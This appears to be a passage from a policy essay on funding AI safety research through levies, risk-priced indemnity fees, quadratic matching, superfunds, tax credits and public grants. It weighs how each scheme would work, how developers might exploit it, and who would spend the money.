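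Developers have an obvious reason to understate the risk. A developer with a $700 million fee would save $70 million by talking the estimate down by a tenth, so the reward for honesty would have to be larger than that. Trout suggests a cheaper solution: leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Developers could still agree to understate the risk together, but each would do better by breaking the agreement and letting its rivals' fees rise. He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ensure that independent experts far outnumber developers. Developers would not be allowed to poll experts shortly before the survey, because the method depends on people predicting the answers from their own knowledge.

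If a developer's own answers are left out when its fee is set, they affect only its rivals' fees, so it may exaggerate the danger. A large enough group of independent experts could outweigh developers that exaggerate the danger and those that understate it. Such a group may be hard to assemble, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for a developer or might like to.

The survey can't correct an error that the experts share. It rewards them for saying what they believe, so if nearly all of them overlook the same danger, the fee will be too low and the experts, unlike an insurer, will lose no money over it. Small choices in the survey's design could also change the fee a lot. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, one wording produced a median estimate of extinction risk twice as high as another. If nine experts put the risk of the $100 billion accident at 0.5 percent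 and a tenth expert puts it at 10 percent, the developer's fee would be $350 million based on the median and about $1 billion based on the mean. Trout doesn't say which he would use.

### Charging for the risk of extinction

Developers would pay the fee before training a model, so it could cover a disaster that left nobody alive to make a claim. This partly answers the objection in Common Dreams that nobody could pay afterwards. Trout accepts that a government couldn't pay either, so for that risk his "indemnity" is simply a tax. He acknowledges that the whole scheme can be seen as one.

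The difficulty is the size of the tax. By Jones's figures, a 1 percent risk of death costs Americans $34 trillion. A training run with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing them all should therefore carry a fee of $34 billion, which is more than the developer in the example owns. At 1 in 10 million, the fee would be $340 million, which the developer could pay. Surveys of experts cannot reliably distinguish these two probabilities, yet the choice between them would determine whether the training run goes ahead. A government that believed the higher figure would do better to ban the run openly than to charge a fee the developer could not pay.

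### Matching developers' gifts

Trout would spend some of the fees through quadratic funding, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. If developers give a project c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the fund pays the difference between that total and the gifts. Three gifts of $1 million produce (1 + 1 + 1)², or $9 million, of which the fund pays $6 million. A single gift of $3 million produces (√3)², or $3 million, and the fund adds nothing. A project that only one developer wants probably has few spillovers, so that developer can pay for it alone.

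The squares and roots are meant to make developers give the right amount. When three developers have each given $1 million, one more dollar from any of them adds about $3 to the project. Each will therefore keep giving until another dollar of research is worth only 33 cents to it. That dollar is then worth $1 to the three developers together, which equals its cost. If five developers each gave $2 million to the $50 million project above, the fund would supply the other $40 million.

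That total counts only what the research is worth to developers. It reflects harm to others only if liability and the fee already make developers pay for that harm, so the matching can work no better than the fee does.

The formula is also easy to exploit. A developer that split its $3 million among ten subsidiaries would get $30 million for its project. Officials should be able to catch this because there would be only a handful of large contributors, but they would find it harder to catch developers who trade favours. If five developers each had a pet project and each gave $1 million to all five projects, every developer would spend $5 million and receive $25 million for its own. These gifts would look like genuine support for five good ideas, and a small group that meets often could easily arrange them.

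The fund would need independent reviewers, because paying four fifths of a project's cost gives developers a reason to propose work that mostly improves their own products. Trout is too optimistic in expecting projects to need little vetting on the grounds that developers would want research that lowers their fees. The fund would also need a ceiling on the match, since the formula has none. Trout wants more tests of both the survey and the matching before anyone relies on them.

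### Funds that pay for damage

Some levies pay for damage instead of research. In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) proposes letting states bill AI developers, and large companies that adopt AI, for public money spent on recovering from harm caused by AI. He models this on a Vermont law under which companies responsible for more than about a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions must pay part of the state's costs from climate change. If AI led to more cyberattacks, for example, the developers whose models contributed would pay a share of the recovery costs.

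The incentive to invest in safety depends on how the state divides the bill among developers. Frazier thinks dividing it may be easier than it looks, because a few companies dominate the market. But a bill based on market share would do little for safety. If five developers with equal shares split the cost of every $100 billion accident, each would pay $20 billion, whoever caused it. If the superfund replaced ordinary liability, halving its own risk would save the developer in the example only $100 million a year, less than the $150 million it would save under liability alone. Charging developers for the harm they cause would preserve more of the incentive, but only if the state could trace each attack to a model, which Frazier calls a big assumption.

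Congress financed the American oil spill fund largely through a flat charge on each barrel of oil, which raises money before spills happen. The fund can pay for clean-up and compensation when the company responsible can't or won't. At an illustrative 10 cents a barrel, a company handling 100 million barrels a year would pay $10 million, however safe its tankers were. Because the charge doesn't depend on safety, oil companies' incentive to prevent spills has to come mainly from the law that makes them liable and lets the fund recover its money from them.

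| Scheme | When companies pay | What the money buys | What a company saves by becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat research levy | Every year | Safety research | Nothing on the levy |
| Trout's indemnity fee | Before each large training run | A government promise to pay, and matched research | Part of the fee, if the survey judges each developer separately |
| Frazier's superfund | After the harm | Public recovery costs | Its share of future bills, if the state can trace the harm |
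| Oil spill fund | On each barrel | Clean-up and compensation | Nothing on the charge |

A fund like the one for oil spills could help victims of an AI accident when nobody can prove which model caused it. It would be dangerous only if developers got immunity in return. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has proposed a similar exchange for copyright. Developers would pay a share of their European revenue into a fund for culture, and the levy would shield them from liability for training on material they find online. If a levy for accidents also gave immunity, the developer in the example would gain nothing from the safety work.

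### Tax credits and public grants

Governments could leave developers untaxed and pay for the research themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a 25 percent tax credit, but the $30 billion developer would need a 50 percent credit to break even on the safety work.

A credit is also useless to a company that owes no tax. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies the credit in cash or let them sell it. The credit would then be a grant, except that the developer would choose the project. The group's original memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes ending the credit after ten years so that Congress has to review whether it worked.

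Advocates of tax credits think credits are easier to pass than mandates. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* presents them as one of several rewards that could get American developers to compete on safety. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that credits can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, which matters to a government that fears losing a race with China. They would also charge unsafe developers by taking back their tax benefits, and spend the money on public safety research. An earlier version of their article, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), proposed escalating tax penalties instead.

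Taking back tax benefits could raise a lot from the richest companies. According to figures Ramzanali cites, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and 1 percent of that is $750 million. The measure would raise much less from a start-up with no tax bill, even if the start-up were more dangerous. Someone would also have to decide which developers were unsafe, so this part of the plan needs the same measure of risk as Trout's fee.

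*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) presents a model in which subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often do harm. A subsidy helps its recipient compete, and rivals may respond by taking more risks. This is a reason to pay for particular research rather than give money to whichever developer seems most responsible.

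Public grants avoid that problem if they go to universities and nonprofits. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, proposes a Global Alignment Fund that governments would finance, at least at first. He calculates that if 11 countries with AI safety institutes, or plans for them, each added 1 percent of their public research spending, the world would spend almost ten times as much on alignment. He argues that even failure would be useful because governments would learn that alignment might have no solution. A flat levy can fund the same research as a grant, but the companies that create the risk pay it instead of taxpayers. They can pass some of the cost on to their customers.

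### What to charge

Most existing rules for frontier AI define a powerful model by the computing power used to train it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that training compute is appealing because officials can measure it, estimate it before a model exists and check it with the companies that run the data centres. But the report advises against using compute alone, because it predicts danger poorly and doesn't reflect how widely people use a model.

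Computing power is also an unstable basis for a levy. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) suggest that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, the size at which several rules begin, an equally capable model in two years might need a ninth of that, or less than a three-thousandth. A fee with a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. Trout's "effective compute" is meant to correct for this, but after one year the highest estimate of the correction would be 20 times the lowest, and the fee might vary by as much.

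Developers can also make a model more capable after they have trained it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways: letting the model compute for longer on each question, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used for the original training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the rules it reviews places any duty on the computing power that models use once in service. A fee per training run would not cover that computing power either.

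Governments could tax the use of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a charge at the point of sale on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It would reach a foreign developer's customers as well as a domestic one's. But their aim is to protect governments' tax revenue and people's living standards as AI replaces workers. A token tax would be the same for a million words of homework help as for a million words about viruses, and it would not cover a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

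A levy based on capability would track risk more closely than one based on computing power. It could apply, for example, to any model less than a year behind the best, which is how *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI. The threshold would then move with the technology, and a developer that only caught up with older models would pay nothing. But a levy based on test results would give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, which is easier than making a busy data centre look idle.

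A flat levy only has to raise money, so a small percentage of AI revenue would do, as long as the law stopped companies from moving that revenue to another part of the business. A levy priced by risk is harder to set because it requires measuring the risk. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, call the probability and harm of an AI catastrophe "inherently speculative" and warn that companies may treat a tax as a price to pay rather than a reason to change.

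Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI will raise little money. This is another problem for any single charge meant both to fund research and to discourage risk. They also point out that a tax on training compute would bring in less as training became more efficient. A research fund that depended on such a tax could run short just as powerful models became cheap to train. It would be safer to finance research from revenue and use a separate charge, or liability, to discourage risk.

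### Where current proposals would send the money

Interest in taxing AI has grown quickly, but very little of it concerns safety research. The aims of Ramzanali's 34 taxes include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities and discouraging layoffs. A bill announced in September would tax AI tokens and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would support workers and infrastructure, but it doesn't specify a tax (Tax Foundation, *AI Tax Policy*), and Kelly's plan gives safety much less attention (Reason Foundation, *Democrats pivot on AI*).

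New York has come closer to a levy for safety research with its RAISE Act. From January 1, 2027, the act will apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). These large developers must each pay a share of the cost of a new state oversight office, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The money pays for supervision rather than research, and the entry does not suggest that safer developers would pay less.

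Government supervision of AI also needs the money. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, at most $10 million for 2026. A $10 million levy on each of five developers would raise five times as much. They cite the precedent of tobacco companies, which pay fees that help fund their own regulator. They also see a political advantage, because the US Senate can pass a tax through its budget procedure with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes.

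### Who would spend it, and on whom

Developers know their models best but prefer research that helps their products. A government agency has no products to sell, but its priorities can change with the next election. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool money in a common fund so that no assessor depends on the company it assesses. A common fund would also suit research, with scientists outside the companies choosing most of the projects. A smaller part of the budget could be allocated through matched gifts, where developers' knowledge of their own problems is most useful.

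The fund might soon have more money than it could spend well. Fox put global spending on alignment research in early 2025 at less than $400 million a year, a generous upper bound. A levy of 1 percent on Anthropic's revenue alone would now raise about $350 million a year. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* argues that it should be easy to increase spending because there are so few safety researchers. But that scarcity also makes it hard to expand the research itself. A fund that doubled salaries might mostly hire people away from developers' own safety teams.

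AI agents may ease this limit. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, by the company's own index. During one week in July, safety projects used 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but 12 percent of the part that AI agents directed. One week at one company is thin evidence, but it suggests that safety research can already use agents. A fund could therefore get a good deal of research done by paying for computing power, though it would still need people who can tell whether the results are right.

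Outside researchers also need access to the most capable models, which developers can refuse regardless of how much funding the researchers have. A levy could let developers meet part of their obligation by providing computing time and supervised access to unreleased models. The fund could save money it couldn't yet spend well and increase its grants over several years as it trained more researchers.
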